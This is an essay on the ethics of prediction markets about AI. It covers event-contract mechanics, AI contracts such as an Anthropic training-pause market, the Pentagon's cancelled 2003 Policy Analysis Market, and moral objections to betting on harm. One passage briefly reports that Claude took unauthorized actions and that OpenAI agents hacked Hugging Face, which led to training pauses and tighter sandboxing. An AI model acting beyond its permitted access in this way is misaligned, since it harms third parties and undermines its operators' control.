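# The ethics of prediction markets on AI development and safety outcomes

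## How event contracts work and which AI questions are traded

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay according to whether a stated future event happens. These contracts once mostly covered politics and economic data. In 2025 and 2026, traders could also buy contracts on artificial intelligence: which company's model would rank first at the end of a month, when a company would release its next system, and whether a company would stop training one for safety reasons.

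People disagree about whether anyone should trade event contracts on AI. Some think it is wrong to profit from harm, whatever good comes of it. Others want the forecasts that the prices provide, and a third group would ban a few contracts and regulate the rest. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly a contract pays on, who decides whether the event happened, and who could have known the outcome early or changed it.

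### From purchase to settlement

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose an exchange lists one on whether a company will pause training by the end of the month, and a Yes position (the holding that pays if the pause happens) costs $0.40. A buyer thinks the real chance is 55%. If she has the chance right, then 55 times in 100 she gains $0.60, which is the $1 payout less her $0.40, and 45 times in 100 she loses her $0.40:

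0.55 × $0.60 − 0.45 × $0.40 = $0.33 − $0.18 = $0.15

So she expects to make 15 cents on a 40-cent stake and can lose at most the 40 cents. Her expected gain is always the probability she assigns minus the price, here 0.55 − 0.40.

For one trader to buy a Yes position at about $0.40, another has to buy a No position at about $0.60. The two payments total $1, which goes to one of the two traders at settlement. Leaving fees aside, one trader's gain equals the other's loss.

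She can also sell early. If a newspaper reports next week that the company is considering a pause, and the Yes price rises to $0.70, she can sell for a 30-cent profit. After that, it makes no difference to her whether the pause happens. In arguments about betting on harm, it is easy to overlook that a trader can profit from a rumour of an event, or from hearing the news a day before everyone else, even if the event never happens.

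The price can be read as a probability because traders buy the side they think is underpriced. At $0.40, anyone who puts the chance above 40% expects to gain by buying Yes, and anyone who puts it lower expects to gain by buying No. Their orders move the price until the money on the two sides balances. Exchanges present this price to the public as a forecast. On *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, the trading page for a contract on the stock market debut of the company behind the Claude models, Polymarket tells visitors that a share at 68 cents implies a 68% chance. Strictly, the price reflects a balance of money rather than an average of opinions, so a rich trader moves it further than a poor one. A trader who must lock up cash for a year will also want a discount.

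The same page also shows how imprecise the displayed probability can be. It gives 65.5% for the outcome "between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion", but Yes costs 68.3 cents and No costs 37.3 cents, so buying both would cost $1.056 for a certain payout of $1. An offer to sell No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to a bid of 62.7 cents for Yes, and 65.5 is the midpoint between that bid and the 68.3-cent offer. Elsewhere, the page gives the chance of the same outcome as 68% and as 62.8%. The differences aren't sinister, but they mean the page gives three probabilities, spread over five points, for one outcome at roughly the same time. Traders had exchanged a total of $319,365 in this market.

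The next step is settlement, the decision on whether the event happened and who gets paid. At Kalshi, a US exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), staff make the decision by checking a source named in the rules. Polymarket uses an outside system called UMA, in which an approved proposer posts an answer with a deposit. The answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set time; if somebody does, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency token vote on it. ClearMarket, a site that catalogues contract rules, lists the Securities and Exchange Commission as the source for the contract on when Anthropic would go public, with a fallback to consensus. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a handbook of uncertain authorship, describes complaints about "dispute hunting", in which traders challenge an answer because the named source has not yet published it in the required form,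 even though everyone accepts the answer in substance.

### Real money, play money and no money

Kalshi and Polymarket both take real money but differ in legal jurisdiction. Polymarket has its headquarters in Manhattan, is legally domiciled in Panama and takes deposits in cryptocurrency, according to a Wikipedia summary reprinted in Omni's *Kristersson har gått om Andersson hos Polymarket*. Polymarket could not operate in the United States from 2022 until 2025, and it now sends American customers to a separate site.

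Manifold has a similar interface but uses play money. Any user can write a question, and its author normally decides the answer. Metaculus has no trading. Forecasters submit probabilities, which the site combines, and once the answer is known, it scores each person for accuracy.

Some questions appear on more than one of these sites. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* was copied from Metaculus and automatically adopted the Metaculus answer. Manifold traders put the chance at 12%. The sites differ in how they reward a correct answer, and this is the difference that matters for ethics. A person with inside knowledge of a training pause can earn a reputation on Metaculus and play currency on Manifold. On Polymarket she can earn money, which gives her a stronger reason both to share what she knows through the price and to misuse it.

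Reuters has counted tens of thousands of markets on share prices, company data and other corporate events across the platforms, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (28 October 2026). Sport is a much bigger business, making up 63% of Polymarket's trades, according to the summary that Omni reprinted. Neither figure isolates AI. The closest thing to a measure is the trading on Anthropic's share listing, which CNA put at tens of millions of dollars across Polymarket and Kalshi combined. Those bets are on the company's finances, and its conduct on safety affects them only indirectly.

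### What people trade

New contracts on AI leaderboard rankings appear every month. Arena, a site where users compare answers from different AI models and vote for the better one, publishes rankings that are used to settle them. Polyguana's archive entry *Will Anthropic have the top AI model on February 28?* shows that this contract settled No in 2025 after $713,800 in trading. A narrower contract covered Arena's web programming ranking at the end of October 2026. Orrery's *Resolution Risk*, a page that checks how contracts will settle, listed it at 56 cents with $6,200 traded in a day, to be settled according to which company owns the highest-ranked model. Staff at AI companies know early how good their unreleased models are, and Arena's own staff see the votes come in. Companies can also influence the result by bringing a launch forward a week, and voters can influence it through their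 votes.

Contracts on technical milestones are similar to those on launch dates. In the spring of 2026, Polymarket listed a contract on the score Claude would reach by 30 June on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. The contract had drawn about $283,000 in trades. A company's evaluation staff know such a score before it is published. The company has less control over the score than over a launch date, but it still chooses when to publish and which model to submit.

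Contracts on release dates are usually worded briefly. "Will a Claude Mythos model be released by April 30, 2026?" stood at 0.9% on Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trading data. Traders had exchanged about $366,000 across all the dates offered for that model. Engineers, marketing staff, cloud providers, customers with early access, and journalists under embargo can all know a release date in advance. A company can also easily move a launch from a Thursday to the following Monday, which can turn every Yes position into a loss. These conditions help explain why OpenAI's announcements have drawn suspicions of insider trading.

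Company decisions range from share listings to halts in training. The biggest AI contract in CNA's report was Polymarket's on the timing of Anthropic's listing, at $6 million by the morning of 28 October. Polymarket files the contract, *Anthropic IPO by __?*, under finance. Executives, directors, bankers and lawyers learn of such decisions early. A handful of executives and directors have complete control over them, and no one else can change them.

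Fewer contracts cover government action. Orrery's *The market moved* reports one, "US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026?", trading at 31 cents with $10,400 of volume. It settles on what the US government does by 31 December. Officials would know the outcome first, followed by the company's lawyers. Officials could also decide the outcome, and the company could probably affect it by conceding what they wanted. This contract concerns an executive act, and no contract on the passage of a particular AI statute has been found with its wording and volume.

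No contract on a specified AI accident, or on an AI catastrophe with deaths, is on record. The closest is financial. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reported a price from 10 October, but a fall in share prices is very different from an AI system escaping its operators' control. Much of the moral argument concerns the missing contracts. If an exchange did list one on accidents, the company's own staff would know about a failure first, and would keep that advantage until the public learned of it. An engineer with the right access might cause the event, and a manager might conceal it until after the contract's deadline. Contracts on human extinction have a different problem, because nobody would be left to collect on a Yes. Metaculus can ask about extinction without this problem because it pays no one.

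### The Anthropic pause contract

The 40-cent price in the worked example comes from a real contract. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket posted on X that there was a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the figure the same day. It warned that a pause of any length would hurt suppliers of chips and data centres, and called 40% "far too high" for investors in AI infrastructure to ignore.

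Neither the text of the post nor the article gave the rules, including what would count as a pause and which source would settle it, or the amount of money behind the price. These omissions are serious because the meaning of "pause" was already unclear. On 1 September Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had halted work in some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which it runs its models. The company disclosed the halt afterwards. OpenAI had meanwhile committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In one sense these were plainly pauses in AI training, but both companies continued training other things.

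A similar contract on Kalshi does have public terms. They appear in full on Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a page where users of a cryptocurrency wallet can trade the contract. It pays Yes if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI "pause any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 1 January 2027, with The New York Times as the source for the outcome. Because the rule says "any", OpenAI's two-week pause would seem to qualify on a literal reading, but Kalshi's staff might not read it literally.

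That contract also restricts who may trade. It bars employees of the "Source Agencies", which here means the staff of The New York Times. Employees of the four AI companies fall under a more general rule that bars anyone who holds material non-public information. These two rules would not stop an Anthropic engineer who knows nothing about a coming pause from buying the contract.

ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* listed the contract at 10% in early June 2026, with about $5,000 traded since it opened and $4 in the previous day. Solflare showed it at 13%. A reader who saw "10%" in a headline could not distinguish this thinly traded price from one based on millions of dollars in trades.

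Play-money questions use different criteria. The Metaculus question that Manifold copied required a company to announce a pause, of any length, on all training runs above a certain size. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* could resolve Yes on a delayed product launch if the company gave safety as the main reason. It stood at 25% with only three traders. The same act by one company could therefore resolve one of these questions Yes and leave another at No, so their percentages don't measure the same risk.

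On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was to improve security and the quality of the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026). StanislavKrym's post on the discussion site LessWrong is titled *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, but Amodei's own word was "delayed". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) also describe it as a delay.

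The October contract probably settled No, because the delay began in November and the public heard of it a month after the deadline. This is inferred from the dates, since coverage of the delay does not mention the contract. The inference would be wrong if the rules counted partial halts like those of the late summer and one had taken place in October. If the contract did settle No, someone who bought Yes at 40 cents on 10 October lost the 40 cents, while a trader who had bought Yes at 30 cents and sold at 40 made a profit even though no qualifying pause happened by the deadline.

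Amodei wrote that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard, but did not give a date in the quoted passage. A delay that starts in November may well follow from discussions in October, when outsiders were still paying 40 cents for Yes. Unlike the traders, anyone in those discussions would have known that a halt was under consideration and would begin too late to count. That person could have profited by buying No at about 60 cents, on a contract that most outsiders would have taken as a test of whether Anthropic was worried. There is no evidence that anyone made that trade.

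## The Policy Analysis Market of 2003 and why it was cancelled

The Policy Analysis Market (PAM) was a US Defense Department research project that aimed to forecast political and military events in the Middle East. In July 2003, a few weeks before trading was due to start, two US senators told reporters that the Pentagon was about to open an online market where anyone could bet on assassinations and terrorist attacks. The Defense Department cancelled the project the next morning.

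### Where the project came from

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who helped design PAM, tells its history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, a website where he also lists the press coverage. He is defending his own project, and his account conflicts with other records on a few points, but it is by far the most detailed.

The Policy Analysis Market had its origins in 2000, when Michael Foster, who ran a quantum computing programme at the National Science Foundation, persuaded the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research, to fund research on prediction markets. Earlier studies had found that such markets forecast elections, film sales and printer sales better than the institutions that normally made those forecasts. DARPA asked for proposals in May 2001. In Hanson's paraphrase, the agency had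 heard that the method worked elsewhere and wanted to see it work on problems the agency cared about.

By December two small firms had won grants of $100,000 each for a six-month first phase. Neoteric Technologies worked with professors at the University of Iowa. Net Exchange, the company of Caltech professor John Ledyard, brought in Hanson and his colleague David Porter, and later the Economist Intelligence Unit, which researches political and economic conditions country by country. DARPA had planned to fund only one of the firms for two more years, with $750,000, but it found the money to continue with both. Net Exchange's project became PAM, and DARPA named the wider programme FutureMAP.

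John Poindexter joined DARPA in 2002, after Foster had started the FutureMAP programme. He was a retired admiral known from the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s. A court convicted him of lying to Congress about it, but a higher court overturned the verdict. At DARPA he ran the Information Awareness Office, and the agency moved FutureMAP into it. He was therefore responsible for the office that paid for PAM, but he did not think of the project or design it. Charles Polk, the president of Net Exchange, named the market and built its website. Hanson writes that he never met Poindexter.

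The move mattered because the same office ran Total Information Awareness, a plan to search commercial databases on millions of Americans for signs of terrorism. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had been fighting that plan for months on privacy grounds. By the summer of 2003 the Senate, but not the House, had voted to cut off all of the office's funding, including FutureMAP's.

### What traders would have bet on

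Net Exchange first wanted the market to cover the whole world. It narrowed the market to the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit charged a lot to judge afterwards how much instability each country had suffered. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) lists the eight remaining countries: Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey.

Traders would forecast five things for each country in each quarter: military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement. They would also forecast American economic output, world trade, US military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism. Hanson puts the total at about a hundred basic markets. The designers also left room for a few miscellaneous events they had not yet chosen. Looney, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives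 US recognition of Palestine as an example and says Net Exchange would have added such contracts as situations arose.

Hanson cared most about letting traders combine these forecasts. An analyst might want to know how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, then stability in neighbouring countries, and then the price of oil. Looney reproduces an example from PAM's website that combined the overthrow of the Jordanian monarchy with the survival of the Iraqi regime after one month of war.

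| | Iraqi regime survives the month | Iraqi regime does not survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordanian monarchy overthrown | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordanian monarchy not overthrown | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Each inner cell is the price of a contract that pays $1 if both events happen. A contract on the overthrow of the monarchy alone costs 35 cents. If the Iraqi regime survives the month, the implied chance of an overthrow is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 60%, and if the regime falls, it is 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 10%. These prices imply that an overthrow is more likely if the regime survives, but not that the regime's survival would cause it.

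A trader who thinks 60% is too low can bet on that figure alone. She buys ten contracts on both events for $3.00 and sells six contracts on the Iraqi regime's survival, also for $3.00, so the package costs her nothing up front. If the Iraqi regime falls within the month, all the contracts expire worthless and she breaks even. If it survives and the monarchy falls, she collects $10 and pays out $6. If both survive, she loses $6.

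There are far too many combinations for buyers and sellers to find each other. In the first phase, about a dozen students trading combinations for real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". Net Exchange then turned to a market maker, a mechanism that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade. In laboratory tests, groups of six traders had five minutes to set 255 independent prices, the number needed to describe every combination of eight yes-or-no events (2⁸ − 1). The market maker produced the most accurate prices of the mechanisms the team compared.

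A market maker like this pays for information by losing money to people who know more. Hanson's team had budgeted $50,000 for these losses, so it limited individual bets to "a few tens of dollars". Looney, following a Business Week journalist, gives the limit as $100. That figure may come from confusion with the $100 Net Exchange planned to give each of its first testers.

The sources disagree more widely about the number of traders. The Washington Times (2003) reported that DARPA would sign up 1,000 people from Friday 1 August, start trading on 1 October and have at least 10,000 traders by 1 January. According to Hanson's archive, 100 testers would start on 1 September and the public would join on 1 January. He explains that doubt over funding had shaped this plan, so the website was probably out of date. A remark by Senator Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat and a critic of the programme,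 supports Hanson's smaller figure. Dorgan told reporters on 29 July that the person in charge of the programme had just talked in The Wall Street Journal about signing up "the first 100".

### Two days in July

PAM wasn't secret. *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market*, a list in the archive, includes a television interview and a Chicago Tribune article from March 2003. In June the team began giving talks and pointing people to the website. Polk had put a sample trading screen in the faint background of a page. The screen showed a few colourful events, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack from North Korea.

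On the morning of Monday 28 July, Wyden and Dorgan read the screen from the market's website aloud to reporters. In the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Dorgan describes a government betting parlour that would take wagers on Arafat's murder and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. Wyden said that he and Dorgan had spent a couple of weeks going through the site and were relying "on the Web site alone". Both senators repeatedly told reporters to get the details from DARPA.

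DARPA was slow to respond. Its spokesman had no reply ready for Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD's Terrorism Futures Market* (2003). The Washington Times did quote a written statement from the agency, so Hanson is wrong to write that it "said nothing". But the statement can't have helped Hanson much, because in it DARPA defended the programme as a way to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks", which was close to what the senators had accused it of.

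The Pentagon took the page down within a couple of hours, as Dorgan recounted in Federal Document Clearing House's *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon* (2003). It cancelled the market on Tuesday morning. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz told a Senate hearing that he shared the senators' shock but praised DARPA as "brilliantly imaginative", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism*. Tony Tether, DARPA's director, said the money would go to "more fruitful pursuits". By then Bill Frist, the Republican leader in the Senate, had also written to the chairmen of two committees about the funding, as The Washington Times (2003) reported, so the administration could not count on its own party for support.

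Hanson dates Poindexter's resignation to the following day, 30 July. The headlines in *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*, another of the archive's lists, date it to 31 July, but an Agence France-Presse headline from 13 August describes him as still about to leave. Two months later the government ended all of his office's research.

Hanson's main complaint is that the senators "falsely" accused the team of planning bets on individual terrorist attacks, and that nobody in Congress checked whether this was true. He has a point about PAM, whose planned markets covered totals such as casualties per quarter. Looney confirms that assassinations were not on the official list of likely contracts. However, in May DARPA had described FutureMAP to Congress using a market on a biological attack against Israel, with one contract that "pays $1 if an attack takes place". The senators quoted the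 question in their letter to Poindexter, published on the news site Scoop. They conflated PAM with the wider FutureMAP programme, but they did not invent the example. Wyden also said he had written to ask for details of the programme and received no answer.

### The objections, one at a time

Wyden and Dorgan's first objection was moral, and it did not depend on whether PAM worked. Wyden said that academic discussion of forecasting "misses the central point". Dorgan objected especially to bets on how many American soldiers would be killed, at a time when soldiers were dying in Iraq. In *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market*, a letter to The Washington Post, Dorgan (2003) called it "morally bankrupt" for a government agency to make a profitable game of such deaths. He also asked how the king of Jordan, an ally, would feel to learn that the Pentagon was taking bets on his overthrow.

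PAM's design didn't address most of these objections. Hanson's own list of things to forecast included US military casualties, and instability in Jordan was a central part of the market. Limiting the stakes to a few tens of dollars doesn't resolve the objection that the government shouldn't invite people to profit from deaths at all. The team could have dropped the casualty markets and kept the rest. But no design could have settled the philosophical question of whether betting on deaths is wrong when the bet harms nobody.

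The charge that PAM would pay terrorists, by contrast, depends on how much they could have won. Wyden asked why terrorists would not bet on their own attacks to raise money for al-Qaeda. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Pointy Heads, Deadly Game* likewise accused the designers of "letting terrorists profit from their mayhem". At the 5-cent price in Wyden's own illustration, a $50 stake buys 1,000 contracts and wins $950. The actual winnings would have been smaller, since a market maker raises its price as someone buys. The senators understood from the site that a trader needed only a user name and some money, so a group could have opened several accounts, but PAM would still have been a poor way to finance a terrorist organisation. Looney adds that anyone planning an attack could already make far more money trading oil futures or airline shares.

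I think the stake limit answers this objection for the version of PAM that was about to open, but not for a large version, and the administration had asked Congress for $8 million to continue FutureMAP over the next two years.

The Nobel Prize-winning economist Joseph Stiglitz made a more general version of the argument in *Terrorism* (Stiglitz, 2003). He pointed out that someone who insures his house for 110% of its value has a reason to burn it down. He also complained that rich and sophisticated traders could protect themselves against terrorism while other Americans stayed exposed. Both points apply to a bigger market than the one Net Exchange was building, because nobody can insure much with a few tens of dollars.

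Wyden also worried about people with inside knowledge, and said that anyone who knew of a coming attack should call the FBI instead of buying contracts. Small stakes make it less likely that someone would keep quiet for the money, but they also give an informed person very little reason to trade.

The senators feared that terrorists would manipulate the market, misleading American intelligence by betting against their own plans. Stiglitz argued that anonymous trading would let a few people push the price in a thin market and create false alarm or false security, while trading without anonymity would keep away people who know something about terrorism. PAM's website promised that DARPA would not see traders' identities or funds, but as Wyden acknowledged, that promise did not cover the company running the market.

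The team had taken manipulation seriously from the start and ran laboratory experiments on it. The limit on bets would also have restricted how far one account could move a price. But it would have restricted honest traders too, so someone who spotted a false price could have done little to correct it. Nothing on the website indicated how the operator would stop one person from using many accounts.

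Few critics in July 2003 seem to have argued that PAM would inform enemies, but a public price on what would happen if American troops left Saudi Arabia would have been as easy for foreign governments to read as for the Pentagon. Hanson's team had considered running markets inside government agencies. It chose a public market because agencies had legal trouble paying each other on the outcome of a bet, and because no single agency was keen to take part. Neither reason concerned whether the prices were safe to publish. Looney later suggested public markets for background conditions and a secure internal market, open mainly to government analysts, for terrorism itself.

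The last objection was that PAM would forecast badly. Wyden doubted that the country had 10,000 experts on the Middle East. Dorgan cited the dot-com crash and Enron. Stiglitz asked who would have the information. He wrote that farmers know about their own crops and voters know how they will vote, but that if 1,000 members of the public knew about terrorist plots, the authorities should investigate them rather than reward them.

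Looney took this objection more seriously than the others, and he thought DARPA had oversold its case. He compared how investors reacted to two space shuttle accidents. After Challenger exploded in 1986, they quickly marked down shares in Morton Thiokol, which had made the faulty part, months before the official inquiry finished. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, they did the same to Thiokol's new owner, whose shares fell by about 12%. But suspicion soon settled on foam from a fuel tank made by Lockheed Martin, whose shares had fallen by only about 3%. Traders seem to have wrongly blamed Thiokol because they remembered the earlier accident.

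Prediction markets also have difficulty forecasting events that a government wants to stop. If the price of a contract on a leader's assassination rises, his guards will take more care, and the assassination becomes less likely. Traders who expect this won't push the price up. Looney dismissed the example because PAM was unlikely to list assassinations, and suggested that conditional contracts could deal with American policy responses.

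He concluded that PAM would have worked best on subjects such as Saudi economic growth or a royal succession, where plenty of people outside the US government know something useful, and that it would have been much less useful for predicting attacks. PAM's defenders can answer the moral objection by saying that the market had little to do with terrorism, or they can claim, as DARPA did, that it would have helped to prevent terrorism, but each answer weakens the other.

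### Did the better-informed journalists like it?

The first newspaper editorials were scathing, but some writers soon took PAM's side. The economist Hal Varian's article of 31 July was headlined "A Good Idea With Bad Press". Hanson's *The informed press favored the Policy Analysis Market* (2005) tested whether journalists who knew more about PAM were more likely to favor it.

Hanson collected 396 articles. Independent raters scored each article's impression of the Policy Analysis Market on a seven-point scale, according to a 2005 summary on Econlib, an economics site. Hanson compared the scores with six signs that an article was well informed: it mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge, it appeared longer after the controversy broke, it was longer, it was news rather than opinion, its publication was prestigious, and its publication came out less often. He reports in the abstract, reprinted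 in the blog post *terrorism futures*, that all six predicted a more favourable impression. His regression also predicted that a 2,000-word news article in a prestigious monthly, published 100 days later and mentioning an insider, would be solidly favourable.

Using independent raters was a safeguard, since Hanson did not score articles about his own project. But he chose the six signs, and most of them have other explanations. The people with first-hand knowledge of PAM were largely those who had built it, including Hanson. A reporter who interviewed him heard the case for the market from a committed advocate, and may have written a kinder article because Hanson was persuasive. News reports also tend to be milder than opinion pieces. Once the Pentagon had cancelled PAM, its critics had little reason to keep writing, so later articles came disproportionately from people who found the idea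 interesting. Bob Knaus, a reader of the Econlib post, offered another explanation for the later articles, which was that it takes time to develop a rationale for a bad idea.

Evidence on articles like the hypothetical monthly one is also limited, since the archive's list of coverage that mentions Hanson has only four items from monthlies in 2003, one of them in Nature Immunology. A more convincing study would have had someone else choose the signs and checked whether the result held without the articles that quoted PAM's designers. Even then, the result would have had little bearing on the moral objection, because a journalist can know exactly how a combined contract works and still think it wrong to take bets on soldiers' deaths.

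### What an unopened market can show

*The Policy Analysis Market* (Hanson, 2007) is subtitled "A Thwarted Experiment", which seems fair because nobody learned whether PAM's prices would have been more accurate than the CIA's analysts, or whether anyone would have tried to manipulate them. It is also uncertain whether the market would have opened on time. In the comments on Econlib, a critic writing as dsquared pointed out that the website had five plain pages and no visible rules on eligibility, settlement or disputes. Hanson answered that the team had tested prototype software, made progress on the other problems, and was a month from trading with its first 100 users.

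The cancellation is better evidence about politics, but its cause is still hard to determine. Moral outrage clearly mattered, but PAM also belonged to an office that the Senate had already voted to close over privacy concerns, and many in Congress distrusted the man who ran it. A similar market in a different agency might have survived, or at least lasted long enough for someone to ask about the stake limits.

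Those limits are the main reason to be careful about applying the case to AI. PAM's best defence against the charge that it would pay people to do harm was that nobody could win much. Traders on Polymarket had exchanged $6 million on the timing of Anthropic's share listing alone, so anyone defending AI contracts at that scale would need a different defence.

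## The view that betting on harm is wrong whatever its effects

Some opponents of the Policy Analysis Market think certain bets are wrong even when they hurt nobody, so neither tiny stakes nor accurate forecasts would make them acceptable. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, is the best-known defender of this view, which he set out in his 2012 book *What Money Can't Buy*.

In an interview for American public television, Sandel asked Solman whether it is wrong for two people who see a stranger walking unsteadily to bet on how long he will live (Solman, 2012, *Betting on Death*). The stranger never hears of the bet, and it doesn't shorten his life. Solman called it "creepy". People who agree with him give different reasons, and a reason for condemning this bet may not apply to a contract about AI.

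### What a bet does to the bettor

Sandel's own reason is what he calls corruption. *What Money Can't Buy*, Will Patrick's reader's notes on Sandel's book, defines corrupting a practice as treating it by a lower standard than it deserves. Sandel (2013) thinks this has happened widely as market reasoning has spread into family life, health and criminal justice, where people used to follow other norms.

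Applied to death, the argument is roughly that we owe a dying stranger some concern, or at least shouldn't want him to die sooner. Someone who has bet on his early death gains if he dies early. She begins to follow his health as she would a share price, which on this view is the wrong way to regard a person even if she never acts on it.

One of his examples is the viatical, an investment in the life insurance of a dying person. Suppose a sick man sells a $100,000 policy to an investor for $50,000. He gets money while he can still use it, and the investor collects when he dies, so she earns more the sooner he dies. If he dies after a year, she doubles her money. If a new treatment keeps him alive for ten years, her return falls to about 7% a year, less the premiums she has paid. The London Review of Books' *What Money Can't Buy* notes that banks have since packaged such policies into tradeable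 "death bonds".

An obvious reply is that many respectable people make money from death. Undertakers do, and the economist Alvin Roth points out in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007) that sellers of annuities do too, since they pay customers an income for life and gain when customers die early. One answer is that an undertaker profits from death in general, while an investor in someone's life insurance policy needs that particular person to die. This is a good distinction, but it may also excuse an investor with a small share in each of a thousand policies. She has little stake in any one death, so she is more like the annuity seller than like someone betting on a single person's death.

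It is also unclear whether corruption is an effect. If Sandel means that betting on deaths gradually makes people callous, researchers could test this by following bettors, and he might be wrong. If he means that wanting a stranger dead for money is bad in itself, he needs no study, but his argument covers only people who want that. A trader who bets No on the death hopes the stranger will live, and one who buys Yes at 10 cents and plans to sell at 20 needs only a health scare.

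Sandel's defenders have a decent answer to this. One of the two people at the window is presumably betting that the stranger will last a long time, and the scene is still creepy. On this account, both are wrong to make a game of his life, whichever side they take. But that is a milder charge than wanting him dead, and it would also apply to a good deal of black humour.

### Gaining from someone else's disaster

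Another argument is that people should not gain from a disaster that others suffer, however sorry the winners feel. *Betting on Terrorism (A)* (Freeman, Mead and Mattingly, 2010), a business school teaching case, describes the outcry of 2003, when politicians, the media and the public called the Pentagon's market a way of profiting from disaster.

Taken literally, the principle condemns too many people. A reporter who covers plane crashes and an analyst who studies them for an airline both earn a living from crashes. They can say that their employers pay them for their work, and that their salaries don't depend on the next crash. A trader can also say that she earns her money through work, since she has to know more than other traders to win regularly. But unlike the reporter and the analyst, she collects on a bet that a plane will crash only if it does.

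Short selling is a harder case. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. If she suspects that a manufacturer's planes are unsafe, she can short its shares and profit from a crash. Roth lists short selling among the trades that people have at some time found repugnant, yet it is now an ordinary part of finance. Someone who accepts it needs a reason to forbid a contract that pays out if a plane crashes. One possible reason is that the short seller is betting on the company's value and can also win because of weak sales or a bad merger, while the contract pays only if there is a crash. This difference affects what each trader has to hope for, but not what happens to the passengers.

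Catastrophe bonds are only a weak counterexample to this view. An insurer sells the bond to investors, who receive interest and get their money back unless a specified disaster occurs, such as a hurricane of a certain strength hitting Florida. The investors lose money in the disaster, so they hold something like a No position. The insurer keeps their money, but only when it owes its own customers a great deal in claims. Neither side profits from the disaster, so a person can approve of these bonds and still object to a stranger buying Yes on hurricane deaths.

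These cases suggest a narrower principle, under which nobody should take a position that leaves them better off overall because other people came to harm. Some short selling still violates it. A defender of both the principle and short selling will probably say that short sellers are useful because they expose overpriced companies. But if usefulness can excuse a short seller, it can also excuse a trader whose bets improve a forecast, and the objection then depends on the effects of betting.

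### When the government offers the bet

In 2003, Wyden and Dorgan objected particularly to the Defense Department's part in the scheme. A government acts in the name of all its citizens, including the families of soldiers who die, so it might be wrong for a government to offer a bet that private people may make among themselves. *Roll the bones* (Ted, 2003), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes Hanson's reply that if terrorists traded on their plans, the government would in effect be bribing them for information, as it already bribes agents. This is a fair point about the payment, but intelligence agencies pay their informers in secret and don't invite the public to bet.

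The argument barely applies to Polymarket's AI contracts, because a private company offers them. It would apply if a government institute opened a market on deaths caused by AI to improve its own forecasts. Kalshi falls somewhere in between. Governments allow many things that they would be wrong to organise, and the CFTC supervises the exchange but doesn't design or pay for its contracts.

### Is repugnance a reason?

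Some people object to death bets only because they find the bets disgusting and believe most other people do too. They think this is enough to justify a ban. Roth's paper is about such reactions but does not defend them.

Roth argues that when enough people find a trade repugnant, their aversion limits which markets can exist as firmly as technology does. He learned this partly from kidney transplants. The law forbade paying donors, so he and his colleagues helped to organise exchanges in which a patient with a willing but incompatible donor swaps donors with another such patient. He advises economists to stop assuming that explaining the gains from trade clearly enough will overcome people's disgust.

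Roth does not claim that repugnant trades are wrong, or that legislators should ban whatever disgusts voters. His table of trades that people have at some time found repugnant includes slavery, but also interest on loans, gay marriage, life insurance and prediction markets. He finds these reactions hard to predict, and notes that general prediction markets thrived after politicians had denounced the one on terrorism. He also suggests that life insurers, who lobbied against viaticals (sales of dying people's life insurance policies to investors), may have used other people's moral feelings to protect their own profits.

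Repugnance could still be evidence, because a strong reaction that lasts may point to something wrong that people can't yet put into words. Roth quotes a participant in a discussion of organ sales who thought that almost everyone feels disgust in the first ten seconds, but that after thinking about it, some people come to favour sales while others stay opposed for deeper reasons. If that is right, disgust is a good reason to look for an argument, and the case for a ban depends on the arguments people find.

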